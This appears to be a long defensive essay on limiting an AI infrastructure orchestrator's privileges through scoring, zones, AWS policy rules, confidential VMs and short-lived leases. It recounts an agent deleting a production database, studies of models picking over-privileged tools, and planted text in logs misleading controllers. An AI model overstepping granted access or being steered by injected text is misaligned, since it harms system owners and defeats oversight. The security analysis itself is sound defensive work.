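The removals cut the control score by more than half but leave the data score at its maximum because of the restore job. To restore data, the orchestrator reads from backups and writes to production, and the smallest unit containing both is the tenant. The distance is therefore 1/2, which is doubled to give a data score of 1. The other three jobs need no access to stored customer data, so giving restores a separate identity would reduce the orchestrator's data score to 0.

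The scores also have limits. The control score is 477 whether the orchestrator can change 130 services or 580, because it reflects only the widest scope of each type. It has no separate weight for deletion, so removing the kind of permission that led to the loss of PocketOS's database might not change the score. The data score depends on how the owner draws the hierarchy. Moving the backups zone into the production management group would cut the data score from 1 to 1/4 without changing any permissions.

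The greatest risk is scoring only the permissions assigned directly to the orchestrator. Permission to edit one pipeline adds nothing to the orchestrator's direct score of 477, but its effective score, which includes permissions it can reach indirectly, is 999. An owner should therefore trace every permission the orchestrator's credentials lead to before calculating the scores, then report them beside the number of services. Scores calculated this way are good for spotting a sudden increase in access from one month to the next.

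### Evidence that excess permission is common

Parkinson and colleagues cite three figures on excess permission, and all three need qualification. The claim that identities use only 1% of their permissions comes from a blog post, Microsoft (2023), which summarises Microsoft's permissions report of that year. Microsoft based the report on more than 500 risk assessments but doesn't explain how it chose the organisations. The report also advertises a Microsoft product for removing unused permissions.

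The average also hides large differences between identities. More than 60% had used none of their permissions in 90 days. Software identities, which include orchestrators, used less than 5% of theirs. Over half of all identities were super-users. Cloud platforms offered more than 40,000 permissions, so a super-user that used 400 of them would still be using only about 1%.

Later and competing estimates are somewhat higher. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* says 2% of permissions are used, and the security company Permiso found 5.3% across all users and roles in 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Cloud Apps Still Demand Way More Privileges Than They Use*. Both companies sell security products, but all the estimates put unused permissions at roughly 95% or more, which is precise enough for an owner to justify an inventory.

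The second figure, that 99.8% of 447,238 GitHub workflows (automated pipelines) had too much privilege, comes from Koishybayev and colleagues. At the time, GitHub let every workflow write to its repository unless the developer chose otherwise, and only 0.2% of the workflows specified their own permissions. The researchers counted the rest as over-privileged without checking whether each one needed write access. Some probably did, because the sample consisted of repositories whose workflows updated the repository or used GitHub's programming interface. The figure is stronger evidence that developers keep default permissions than that 99.8% of workflows didn't need write access.

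Developers have since begun to specify permissions slightly more often. Huang and Lin's *Revisiting Security Practices for GitHub Actions Workflows* compared 2022 and 2024 versions of 18,938 workflows from active, popular repositories. The share that specified no permissions fell from 84.7% to 74.9%. Most workflows still relied on the default even though GitHub had promoted better practice during those two years, so an orchestrator's default should be no access.

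The third figure concerns what agents do with excess privilege. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three low-privilege and three high-privilege tools, any of which could complete the task. The low-privilege tools sometimes failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a high-privilege tool before trying all the low-privilege ones.

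Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The highest rate was 64.9%, for the small open model Qwen3-8B, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Infrastructure tasks were among the worst for most models, and DeepSeek-v3.2's rate on them was 46.4%. Failures made the problem worse even for GPT-5.2, which chose a high-privilege tool 5 times at the outset, 13 times after trying one low-privilege tool and 35 times after trying two. An orchestrator will meet these conditions because it works mostly on systems that are already failing.

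These tests involved no attacker and used simulated tools. *FORTIS* (2026), another test under ordinary conditions, found that when a request names several targets, models tend to pick a tool that covers many resources at once, even though they could use a narrower tool on each target in turn. An orchestrator asked to restart five services might therefore use a command that covers a whole region.

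Telling the model which tools are powerful helps only partly. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models and labelled each tool with its privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. But on most models, the labels mainly delayed the use of a powerful tool until the others had failed. Combining the labels with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without any high-privilege tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

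These results also complicate the comparison with logs, because an orchestrator that used a powerful tool where a weaker one would have worked will appear to need the excess permission. For each powerful operation in the logs, the owner should check whether a narrower one would have worked.

### The case for a super-user control plane

Some owners give the orchestrator unlimited rights on purpose. They can argue that nobody can foresee every fault. Companies use an AI instead of a script because it can handle problems no one planned for, and a list of permissions written in January may not fit a fault in June.

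An orchestrator with limited permissions can still respond to many faults that its owner never imagined, because the operations it is allowed, such as restart, scale, redeploy and restore, each work on many kinds of fault. Unlimited rights would also permit harmful repairs that nobody imagined. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber security agencies wrote together, gives the example of an agent told to maximise uptime that disables security updates to avoid reboots. However, if a new kind of fault occurs in a zone the orchestrator can't change, such as the login service, it can only diagnose the fault and call a person.

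A missing permission can also prolong an outage, and an owner can estimate the extra downtime. Suppose the limits block six good repairs a year at the example company, and each delay keeps one service down for an extra 15 minutes. The limits then add 90 service-minutes of downtime a year, where a service-minute is one service down for one minute. A mistake that took down all 600 services for 24 hours would add 864,000. The limits would be worth having if they prevented even one such mistake in 9,600 years.

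The result changes if the blocked repairs occur during large outages. If each delay adds 30 minutes to the outage of a whole region of 150 services, the limits cause 27,000 service-minutes of extra downtime a year, and to justify that they have to prevent one company-wide loss every 32 years. Some owners might reasonably doubt that they would. The calculation leaves out permanently lost data, which would count in the limits' favour, but it shows that an owner should prepare permissions for region-wide failures in advance and have an emergency route for repairs those permissions don't cover. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging least-privilege systems by false denials, delay and the burden on users as well as by the attacks they stop. The numbers here are invented, and an owner can replace them by counting blocked repairs.

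The strongest technical argument against narrow permissions is that they would break reconciling software, which has to be able to create, change and delete everything it manages. Such software continually compares a system with a written description of how it should be and corrects any difference. Kubernetes works this way. Terraform does the same, but only when a person or program runs it.

That is a reason to give wide rights to the reconciling software rather than to the language model. The software follows fixed rules, and the orchestrator can propose changes to the description without holding the software's credentials. This helps only if something checks the proposals, because anyone who can freely edit the description has the software's full authority. Grigorev lost his database when Terraform, working as designed, deleted everything in the wrong state file. A company can also run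 a separate copy of the software in each zone so that no copy covers all 600 services. Some component must still be able to rebuild the identity zone from nothing, which effectively makes it a super-user. That component doesn't need to include an AI, and people can keep it switched off until they need it.

The last argument is that many small permissions lead to mistakes. With tens of thousands of permissions to choose from, administrators get some wrong. Microsoft describes least privilege as "nearly impossible to do manually and at cloud scale". According to Dark Reading, owners usually grant too much to avoid coming back for more later. A rushed administrator who is confused by a denied request may respond by granting every permission.

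*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could change a person's permissions for every task. But an agent receives its task as text, so software can work out the permissions each time. This works best when the tasks are few and well defined. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a task description can be ambiguous, and that someone may manipulate a prompt to request more access than the owner intended. The example company can avoid most of this difficulty by writing one role for each of its four jobs and applying each role zone by zone. A one-person business such as Grigorev's may do better with two or three simple boundaries than with a detailed policy that nobody maintains.

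For the example company, these arguments justify wide rights in a few places but not a super-user orchestrator. The company could let the orchestrator do almost anything within staging, which engineers can rebuild from code, as long as staging contains no credentials for other zones. Reconciling software can hold wide rights within each zone. Outside staging, the orchestrator should have only the rights its jobs need.

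### What governments and researchers recommend

The six agencies, from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, reject the super-user design outright. In their guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agentic AI "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". They also recommend that organisations:

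- prohibit agents from changing their own privileges
- define separate roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", so that planning, reading and acting do not all fall to one agent
- require short-lived credentials for high-impact actions
- check identity and authorisation at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date
- leave it to designers and operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

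More than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society in 13 countries reached a similar consensus after an AI safety meeting in Singapore the same month. They recommend limiting an agent to the minimum access its current task needs and adjusting that limit as the task changes. Any increase should require explicit authorisation, so an agent should not simply keep the permissions it had at deployment. Under their proposal, developers would build checks that run before each tool call, the companies that deploy agents would set the limits and decide when an agent must ask again, and cloud platforms would provide isolated environments. They describe least privilege as one of the clearest areas of agreement on managing AI agents, though not yet an enforceable regulation.

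The six agencies go further and say organisations should use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out much of what the example company wants. Scaling a service in staging probably qualifies, but deploying to a production region or restoring customer data does not. This restriction is not entirely consistent with the agencies' approval rules for high-stakes actions, which an agent confined to low-risk tasks would never take. Their advice to expand an agent's access in phases is a workable compromise. The company could begin with diagnosis and changes to the 130 staging services, then add restarts in one production region, and leave restores until last because they require access to customer data.

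## Dividing the infrastructure into zones with separate credentials

If the example company starts by letting its orchestrator change only the 130 staging services, a mistake or a stolen credential in staging must not be able to affect production. PocketOS's staging and production environments were not separate zones in this sense, because its agent held a token that worked in both.

### Where to draw the boundaries

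An owner can draw zones by region, environment, function or legal jurisdiction. The example company's six zones combine the first three of these.

Regional zones limit how far a faulty change spreads, because the orchestrator can deploy to one region and check the result before touching the next. They also help in physical disasters. In 2026, drone strikes on or near AWS sites in the UAE and Bahrain seriously impaired two AWS Availability Zones (groups of data centres within a region) in the UAE (Stark and Wilkie, 2026, *Sovereign 2.0*). A company that ran its only login service there could have lost the means to repair its other regions.

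Dividing the infrastructure by environment keeps experiments from affecting customers. Engineers run unfinished software in staging and tend to grant access freely, so credentials are more likely to leak there.

Zones based on function separate services whose loss would do unusual harm. The company's 12 identity and networking services and 8 backup services make up about 3% of the total, but nearly everything else depends on them. AWS's *Best practices for a multi-account environment* recommends grouping systems by the controls they share instead of by reporting structure. For example, a payroll database and its test copy may have the same manager but need different controls.

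Legal jurisdiction is the hardest basis for a zone, because data stored in a country can still be controlled from abroad. Stark and Wilkie argue that the authority to set policy, administrators' access, encryption keys, logs and the right to direct a recovery must also stay inside the boundary. An AI orchestrator can break that boundary just by reading logs, because if its model runs abroad, every log it reads leaves the country as part of a prompt. Stark and Wilkie, who both work for the consultancy Accenture, propose a framework but do not test it. An owner can test a zone against it by cutting the zone off from everything outside and checking whether the people inside can still log in, read the logs, decrypt the data and restore a service.

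### Cloud accounts and Kubernetes namespaces

On AWS, each zone is usually a separate account, which AWS calls its "foundational security boundary". An identity in one account has no rights in another unless someone writes a policy that grants them. Each account also has its own quotas, so an orchestrator stuck in a loop adding copies in staging can't use up production's quotas. AWS's *SEC01-BP01 Separate workloads using accounts* rates the risk of not separating workloads as high. Grigorev nevertheless kept both his sites in one account to save work.

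A Kubernetes namespace is a named subdivision of a cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages together. An administrator can limit a role to one namespace. If administrators divide a production region's 150 services equally among ten namespaces, a credential for one namespace covers 15 services, or 2.5% of the company's total.

Namespaces separate zones less strongly than accounts do, because they divide only the requests that go through the Kubernetes server. Containers from different namespaces can run on the same machine and share its kernel, the core of its operating system. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) notes that programs sharing a machine can read each other's memory through a flaw in the kernel or a misconfigured security setting. Some objects, including the machines themselves, belong to no namespace, so rights over them are not confined to a single namespace.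 An owner can therefore give each zone its own account and cluster, and use namespaces to narrow credentials within each zone.

### Calculating effective rights in AWS

Inside an account, several policies may apply to the same request. Four of them set limits on an orchestrator:

- The identity policy grants rights to a user or role.
- The permissions boundary sets the most that an identity policy can grant to that user or role.
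- The session policy narrows a role's rights for one temporary session.
- The organisation policy, which AWS calls a service control policy, sets the most that anyone in an account can do.

Only the identity policy grants anything. As AWS's *Permissions boundaries for IAM entities* and AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)* explain, an operation has to be allowed by every policy type that applies, and an explicit denial in any of them overrides every permission. In symbols, where ∩ means "allowed by both":

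Effective rights = (identity policy ∩ permissions boundary ∩ session policy ∩ organisation policy) − explicit denials

Suppose the orchestrator has a session for restarting services in the first production region. The table shows how the rule treats four requests. "Silent" means the policy neither allows nor denies the operation, which AWS treats as an implicit denial.

| Request | Identity policy | Boundary | Session policy | Organisation policy | Result |
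|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a web server | allows | allows | allows | allows | allowed |
| Add copies of a service | allows | allows | silent | allows | refused |
| Delete a disk | allows | silent | silent | allows | refused |
| Restart the payments ledger | allows | allows | allows | denies | refused |

AWS (2025) gives the order of evaluation in the documentation for its European Sovereign Cloud. For the web server restart, the steps are:

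1. AWS searches all the policies for an explicit denial that covers the request. It finds none. For the payments ledger it would have found one and stopped here.
2. It checks the resource control policies, which set limits on an account's resources instead of its users. The company has only the default one, which allows everything.
3. It checks that the organisation policy allows restarts.
4. It looks for a resource-based policy, which is one attached to the web server itself. There is none.
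5. It checks that the identity policy, the permissions boundary and the session policy each allow the restart. They do, so the server restarts.

The main exception to the rule is in the fourth step. A resource-based policy can grant rights of its own, and within one account AWS adds them to those from the identity policy, according to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*. If the resource-based policy names a user or a particular session, its grant applies even when the identity policy, the boundary and the session policy don't mention the action. In AWS's example, an employee called Nikhil has a boundary that doesn't mention stored secrets, but he can still read a secret if the policy attached to it names him. He can't open the storage bucket that holds the logs, whatever the bucket's policy allows, because his boundary explicitly denies it.

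A colleague who attaches a careless policy to a bucket of customer data could therefore open it to an orchestrator session meant only for restarts. If the policy names the role instead of the session, the boundary and session policy usually still apply, but not if the policy admits everyone and then uses a condition to select the role. An owner who wants a prohibition to hold should write it as an explicit denial, or leave the operation out of what the organisation policy allows, since AWS checks that policy before the resource's own policy.

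By contrast, an identity can use an encryption key or role only if the policy attached to that key or role allows it, even if the identity's own policy grants broad rights. The company can therefore keep the orchestrator from using a key by leaving the orchestrator out of the key's policy.

Organisation policies have gaps too. They do not limit identities from outside the organisation, the service-linked roles that AWS's own services use, or the management account, from which the owner runs the whole organisation. They do limit the root user, the built-in super-user of each member account, apart from a few tasks. If someone switches off this type of policy, AWS detaches every organisation policy from every account, and switching it back on does not reattach them. An orchestrator with rights in the management account could therefore remove a limit from all six zones at once, so it should have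 no identity there.

An identity should also be unable to change the limits placed on it. In an example from AWS's documentation, an administrator, María, lets a colleague, Zhang, create users, but only with a permissions boundary she has written. If Zhang forgets to attach the boundary, AWS refuses the request. His own boundary forbids him to edit or remove either one. He can still create a user with access to storage he can't reach himself, and AWS acknowledges that María is in effect trusting him with that storage. An orchestrator that can create identities has the same indirect authority, which would not appear in its own permissions.

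### Identity, logs and backups

The login service can issue credentials for every zone, so the orchestrator can read the identity and networking zone but not change it. An exception for small repairs, such as restarting a failed login server, is less dangerous than permission to edit roles, but only if the restart can't load a configuration that the orchestrator has written.

Logs need protection because investigators use them to find out what an orchestrator did, and owners use them to decide which permissions it needs. An orchestrator that can edit the logs could erase the record of a harmful change, either deliberately or by accident, for example by deleting old log files to free space on a full disk. *AWS Multi-Account*, by the infrastructure company Cloud Posse, describes a common arrangement in which a separate account keeps a log archive on storage that nobody can alter. The example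 company has no logging zone, but it could send a copy of its logs to the backups zone, where the orchestrator has no permission to change anything.

Backups are useful only if they survive whatever destroys the original. PocketOS and Grigorev both lost backups in the same deletion as the data, and each recovered only because the cloud provider had another copy, which was luck from the customer's point of view.

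In the example company, three identities handle backups, and each needs different rights:

- The scheduler can add a backup but can't overwrite or delete an old one.
- The orchestrator can read a backup for a restore but can't write to the backups zone.
- A human administrator, who uses a credential that no software holds, can delete a backup before its expiry date.

The backups' encryption keys need the same protection, because deleting a key makes every backup that depends on it unreadable.

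Under this arrangement, an orchestrator can still corrupt production data, which the scheduler then copies into the backups. If the company keeps daily backups for 30 days and notices the corruption after 40 days, every remaining backup contains the damage. The company therefore has to keep some backups for longer than an error might go unnoticed, and the orchestrator must not be able to shorten the retention period.

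### Zones and conduits in industrial control

Engineers who protect factories and power grids use IEC 62443, a series of standards that also covers the traffic between zones. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develops the series with a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). IEC explains that a zone groups equipment by risk. Zones communicate through conduits, which ISA (2020) defines as groups of communication channels that connect two or more zones and share security requirements.

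The owner divides the system into zones and conduits, assesses the risk and sets a target security level for each, and documents the requirements. The four levels rise with the strength of the attacker that the zone or conduit must withstand. IEC describes the target as seven numbers because a zone may need strong protection in some respects and little in others. The numbers cover, in order, identification and authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, timely response to events, and availability.

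For example, the company might set (3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1) for backups, which must stay secret and intact but could be offline for an hour without customers noticing. It might set (1, 1, 1, 0, 3, 1, 1) for staging, which holds no customer data but must not provide a route into production.

Six zones form 15 pairs, each of which could have a conduit, but the example company needs only 11 conduits. The identity and networking zone serves the other five zones, each of the three production regions exchanges data with the backup zone, and staging passes tested software to each region. If the regions don't copy data to each other, the remaining four pairs need no connection, and the company can block traffic between them.

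An orchestrator can create a conduit that network diagrams don't show. If it reads logs in staging and then changes production, text in those logs can influence production even without a network connection between the two. The company should therefore assess the orchestrator as a conduit between every pair of zones where it works. ISA's contents page indicates that the standard also requires the owner's approval, so an orchestrator should not redraw its own zones.

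A zone limits where the orchestrator can do damage but not how severe the damage is. Kolhe (2026), in *AI Security*, describes an agent with broad permission to manage a water treatment plant. An attacker who took over the agent could raise chlorine to toxic levels without leaving the agent's zone, so the owner also has to limit the values that the agent may set. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells access controls for agents, but the example doesn't depend on Okta's products.

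### Keeping data secret from the control plane

Even within one zone, an orchestrator that runs the machines can normally access the data on them. For example, programs store passwords and keys with the Kubernetes server, which handles them as readable text, so anyone who takes over the server can collect them.

C8s, from the company Confidential.ai, removes that access while leaving the control plane able to schedule work. Its programs run in confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host machine never holds. By default, each pod (a group of containers that Kubernetes runs together) gets a virtual machine of its own. The design works in four steps:

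1. The processor measures the software that the virtual machine loads at launch and signs a report of the result.
2. A certificate service, which itself runs in a confidential virtual machine, compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
3. If they match, the service issues the pod a certificate. Other pods accept connections only from pods with such certificates.
4. The service arranges for the pod to receive the keys it needs to decrypt its data, which exist in readable form only inside encrypted memory.

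Suppose a compromised orchestrator tries to place a spying program beside the payments service. Kubernetes accepts the request, but the program doesn't start because it isn't on the approved list. Asad and colleagues conclude that a compromised control plane can only deny service, by stopping pods or refusing to start them. It can't read the pods' data, obtain their keys or join their encrypted network.

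That conclusion follows from the platform's design, but Asad and colleagues, who built the platform, report no tests of it. They also state several limits. The hardware does not fully prevent attackers from inferring secrets from timing, and the design assumes that people with physical access to the machines are honest. Attackers can still exploit a flaw in an approved program, and someone who steals the certificate service's signing key could impersonate approved programs.

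The approved list is the weak point for an orchestrator that deploys software, because each new version has to be added to it. If the orchestrator held the key that signs the list, it could approve its own spying program. The company should give that key to its engineers or to a build system that the orchestrator can't change.

The protection also adds a few hundred megabytes of memory use for each separate virtual machine, according to Asad and colleagues. At 300 megabytes per machine, four copies of each of the 450 production services would need an extra 540 gigabytes, so the company might protect only the services that handle customer records. C8s would not have saved PocketOS's database, since a control plane that can't read an encrypted disk may still be able to delete it.

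### How much zones reduce the damage

To calculate the benefit of zones, suppose each controller (whatever holds the credentials to change a zone) has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, and that a compromise destroys everything the controller can change.

With one super-user for all 600 services, the expected loss is 0.02 × 600 = 12 services a year. With six controllers, one for each zone, it is 0.02 × (150 + 150 + 150 + 130 + 12 + 8), which is also 12. Zones do not reduce the average loss if damage is proportional to the number of services. They also raise the chance of at least one compromise from 2% to 1 − 0.98⁶, or 11.4%, because there are six controllers instead of one.

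The chance of losing everything changes far more. If the six controllers fail independently, it is 0.02⁶, or about 6 in 100 billion. That figure is unrealistically low because real controllers share causes of failure. For example, they may run the same model and read the same planted message. If half of all compromises come from a shared cause that affects all six controllers at once, the chance of losing everything is about half of 2%, or 1%.

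| Arrangement | Expected yearly loss | Chance of losing at least one zone | Chance of losing all 600 services |
|---|---|---|---|
| One super-user | 12 services | 2% | 2% |
| One orchestrator holding six zone credentials | 12 services | 2% | 2% |
| Six independent controllers | 12 services | 11.4% | 6 in 100 billion |
| Six controllers, a tenth of compromises shared | 12 services | 10.5% | 0.2% |
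| Six controllers, half of compromises shared | 12 services | 6.8% | 1% |

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how harm grows with the number of services lost. A company that loses one of its three regions can serve customers from the other two while it restores the first, but it may close if it loses all three and its backups. If harm grows with the square of the number of services lost, six controllers reduce the expected harm by 75% if their compromises are independent and by 38% if half of their compromises are shared.

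Dividing the credentials gives none of this benefit if one orchestrator holds all six narrow credentials at once, because anyone who takes over the orchestrator gets them all. The orchestrator is still a super-user, even if each credential would pass an audit on its own. The company needs either a separate controller for each zone or an orchestrator that holds one zone's credential at a time, and only for minutes. In the second design, a compromise reaches at most 150 services at any moment, or 25% of the total. A check outside the AI must also stop the orchestrator from working through the zones one after another.

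Running a different model in each zone would probably not stop the same planted text from misleading several controllers, because the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in telemetry usually misled both of the models they tested. Giving each controller only its own zone's logs helps more, but a stranger can still send the same message to the public website in every region. The company also needs to keep strangers' text out of what the controllers read.

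The calculation also assumes that losing the 12 identity services costs only 12 services. If whoever controls the login service can reach everything, losing that zone means losing all 600. With a 2% chance of compromise for each of six independent controllers, the expected loss then rises to about 23.5 services a year, nearly twice that of one super-user, and the chance of losing everything returns to 2%, the same as with one super-user. Cutting the identity zone's chance of compromise to 0.1% lowers the expected loss to about 12.3 services and the chance of losing everything to about 0.1%. Better protection for those 12 services therefore does more good than dividing the other 588 more finely.

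### Cross-zone work and shared dependencies

The main ongoing difficulty with zones is work that crosses them. The company's pipeline started 240 deployments in 90 days. If each one passed through staging and all three production regions, the orchestrator would need 960 zone credentials, or about 11 a day. Software can issue these easily, but a person who had to approve each one might soon stop reading the requests.

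Updating regions one at a time is a bigger problem for urgent changes. If a security update takes 30 minutes per region, updating all three in turn takes 90 minutes instead of 30, and the last region stays exposed for an extra hour. The company could allow a faster sequence for security updates, but a faulty update would then also spread faster.

Diagnosing a fault can also require information from several zones. Customers in one region may be unable to log in because of a fault in the identity zone, and a controller that can read only its own region could repeatedly restart healthy services without finding the cause. The company could give a separate diagnostic agent read-only access to several zones. The agent would have to send its findings to the regional controllers in a fixed format, such as a service name and a fault code, because free text could carry a message planted in one zone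 into another.

More zones also mean more conduits to assess. Six zones have 15 possible pairs, and twelve have 66. New limits can lock people out, so AWS strongly advises testing an organisation policy on accounts one at a time, or in small groups, before applying it to the whole organisation.

Shared dependencies are harder to see than conduits. Five of the company's zones use the same login service, so if it fails, people may be unable to repair any of them, even if the zones' credentials are well separated. Copying the login service into every region removes that dependency but gives an attacker more copies to take over. The company could instead let each zone keep working through a short failure. In C8s, if the certificate service stops, running programs continue until their certificates expire, and only new programs have to wait. Longer-lived credentials would help the company's zones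 survive a longer failure, but a stolen credential would also work for longer.

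## Granting extra privilege for a limited time

The example company's orchestrator changed 412 services in 90 days, but throughout that time it could have changed any of the company's 600, because it could edit a pipeline that ran as a super-user. A standing privilege is a right that an identity holds all the time, whether or not a task needs it. Just-in-time elevation replaces it with a lease, a grant that starts when a task needs the right and ends automatically. Each lease has its own scope and expiry time.

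An expiry time alone would probably have saved PocketOS's database. If Crane's domain token had expired an hour after he made it, it would no longer have worked when the agent found it.

In July 2026, Microsoft advised companies to keep an agent's identity stable and limit how long any extra rights last. The agent's everyday role stays minimal. When a workflow needs more, the agent receives a temporary role, a short-lived token or approval for a single action, and it returns to the minimum when the workflow ends. Microsoft also describes how standing privilege builds up without this rule. A team gives an agent permission to read, the job grows to include fixing what the agent finds, and the team adds a broader right than it intended and never revisits it.

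### One elevation from request to log

Suppose the payments service in the first production region has stopped responding. The orchestrator has read the logs using its everyday rights and wants to restart the service. The elevation could go as follows:

1. The orchestrator sends a request with fixed fields: incident 4127, restart, payments service, first region, 20 minutes.
2. The broker, which issues credentials outside the AI, checks the request against the owner's policy. It confirms that incident 4127 is open and concerns this service, that the policy allows restarts there, and that nobody has to approve this one.
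3. The broker issues a credential that can restart this one service and stops working after 20 minutes.
4. The orchestrator orders the restart, and the Kubernetes server checks the credential again. Microsoft recommends that every service check the role and scope on each call instead of trusting the orchestrator.
5. After four minutes, the service is healthy and the orchestrator gives the lease back. If it doesn't, the credential expires at 20 minutes anyway.
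6. The broker and the server log the agent's identity, the role, its scope, the resource, the action, the time and any person the agent was acting for. A shared identifier links the request to the restart.

The second step matters most, because a request can have all the right fields and still be far too broad. Microsoft's instructions for activating a role include a sample request that has a reason, a scope, a start time, a duration and a ticket number, but would grant five hours of access to the whole directory. A ticket number limits access only if the broker looks up the ticket and compares it with the action the orchestrator requests.

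The example company has only four jobs, so it can list in advance which rights each job may request. A company whose agents receive varied tasks as free text might use a classifier, a model that reads each task and predicts which permissions the task needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* tested this approach on 100 tasks from an invented company, weighting each permission by its risk. Fixed limits for each department removed 27.9% of the exposure that would come from granting every permission, and adding the classifier raised the reduction to 84.4%.

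The classifier also withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, more than double the 10% limit that the paper had set before the experiment as the most a company could tolerate. At that rate, an orchestrator with twelve tasks a day would have two or three blocked.

### The first credential

The orchestrator must already hold a credential to prove its identity when it requests a lease. If that credential is a permanent password in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can request any lease the orchestrator could.

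The company can avoid storing a password by having the cloud platform confirm the orchestrator's identity. The platform can tell which program it started on which machine, so it can give that program a short-lived signed identity and renew it automatically. Engineers call this workload identity. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) points out that workload identity verifies which program is running but not whether the program's planned actions are safe.

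The first credential should therefore carry no rights over the infrastructure and only let the orchestrator send requests to the broker. The broker can also reject requests from any machine other than the orchestrator's, which makes a copied credential useless elsewhere.

These measures do not help if an attacker controls the orchestrator, because the attacker can then send requests from the right machine. The attacker can use the first credential to get everything the broker grants automatically, and the company can reduce that access only by narrowing the automatic grants.

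Several agents may also share a first credential without their owner noticing. In Microsoft's identity system for agents, a company creates agents from a template called a blueprint. The blueprint holds the credentials, and each agent's identity holds the permissions, so an attacker who steals a blueprint's credentials may gain control of every agent made from it, according to Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026). If the example company created all its zone controllers from one blueprint, a single theft would undo the separation between zones. The company should create each zone's controller from a separate blueprint.

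### Role activation, short-lived tokens and single-action grants

Cloud companies designed role activation for human administrators. The owner makes a person eligible for a role, and the person activates it when needed, for example by passing a second login check, giving a reason or getting approval. Software generally can't activate a role this way. Microsoft's *Eligible and time-bound role assignments in Azure RBAC* says owners cannot make applications or managed identities eligible for Azure roles, because these "can't perform the activation steps". An owner could probably still use a time-bound active assignment, which works between a start and an end date without activation.

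Microsoft treats roles in its company directory differently from Azure roles. It says an administrator can select an agent identity when assigning a directory role in the same tool, but the directory blocks agents from many of the most powerful roles. Microsoft also says an agent, or a person responsible for it, can request an access package, which is a bundle of rights with approval rules and an expiry date.

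Short-lived tokens suit software better. On AWS, a program calls *AssumeRole* to request a session in a role and receives a token that expires. The minimum session is 15 minutes, and the owner can set the maximum anywhere from 1 to 12 hours. If the program uses one role's session to obtain another, the new session can last an hour at most. GitHub's tokens for installed applications expire after one hour and can be limited to named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note.

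A single-action grant ends when the action does. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, each credential matches a signed description of one operation and works for one transaction. But the underlying tokens come from services such as AWS's and last at least 15 minutes, so the grant is single-use only if the broker makes the change itself and never gives the token to the agent.

| Method | Shortest duration | Time left over after a two-minute job |
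|---|---|---|
| Role activation, Microsoft directory | 5 minutes before the user can end it early | 3 minutes |
| Session token, AWS | 15 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Application token, GitHub | Expires after 1 hour | 58 minutes |
| Single-action grant | Ends with the action | None, if the broker keeps the token |

The leftover time in the table assumes that nobody withdraws the token early, but withdrawing a right also takes time. Microsoft's directory removes a role within seconds, but an application that has cached the old role may keep accepting it. The revocation delay therefore depends on the slowest application that relies on the role, and an owner has to measure the delay in that application.

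### How much exposure a time limit removes

A zone-hour is one hour during which the orchestrator can change one zone. Standing write access to all six zones gives it 6 × 24 = 144 zone-hours a day. Twelve 20-minute leases a day, each for one zone, are slightly more than its deployments need and would give it 12 × 1/3 = 4 zone-hours, or 1/36 as much.

Some of that reduction comes from removing access to zones the orchestrator never needed to change. If it had standing access to only the three production regions and staging, it would have 96 zone-hours a day, and the leases would reduce this by a factor of 24.

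Narrowing each lease can reduce access more than shortening it. Standing access to 600 services comes to 14,400 service-hours a day. Twelve 20-minute leases a day, each covering a production region of 150 services, come to 600 service-hours. If each lease covers a single service, the total is 4 service-hours.

These figures are a good measure of the danger from a stolen credential. Under standing access, a thief who copies the orchestrator's infrastructure credentials at a random moment always gets one that works. If the twelve leases don't overlap, they are active for a total of 4 hours out of 24, so the thief has a one-in-six chance of getting a working credential, which will last another 10 minutes on average.

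The figures are much less informative about a compromised orchestrator. If the broker automatically approves routine requests, the orchestrator can request leases in four zones at once and renew each one when it expires. Its access is then limited by the envelope, the most that the owner lets it receive without a policy change, and the expiry times hardly matter.

Even a single 20-minute lease leaves enough time to do a lot of damage. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and at the rate reported from Stryker, the intruder could have wiped nearly 9,000 devices in 20 minutes. A lease should therefore exclude deletion unless the orchestrator's job requires it. The broker should also check each request against evidence the orchestrator can't create, such as an alert from a separate monitoring system.

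### Elastic least privilege

A cap on the total privilege an agent can hold over a day would also limit an orchestrator that triggers its own grants. Parkinson and colleagues propose such a cap in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Each minute of extra privilege uses some of the agent's budget, and the agent can see how much before it chooses what to do.

The design sets three boundaries on the agent's privileges. The baseline is what the agent holds without a lease. The envelope, set by the owner, contains the baseline and everything the agent may lease. The company's security staff set the ceiling, which forbids certain combinations of properties in one session. The main one is exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, and a way to change things or send data out.

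A property stays attached to the session after the agent gives up the right that caused it, because the agent may still remember what it read. The property disappears only when the session ends and the system discards the agent's memory of that session. The issuer, the component that grants the leases, starts a session only when an owner begins a task, so the agent can't remove a property by asking for a new session.

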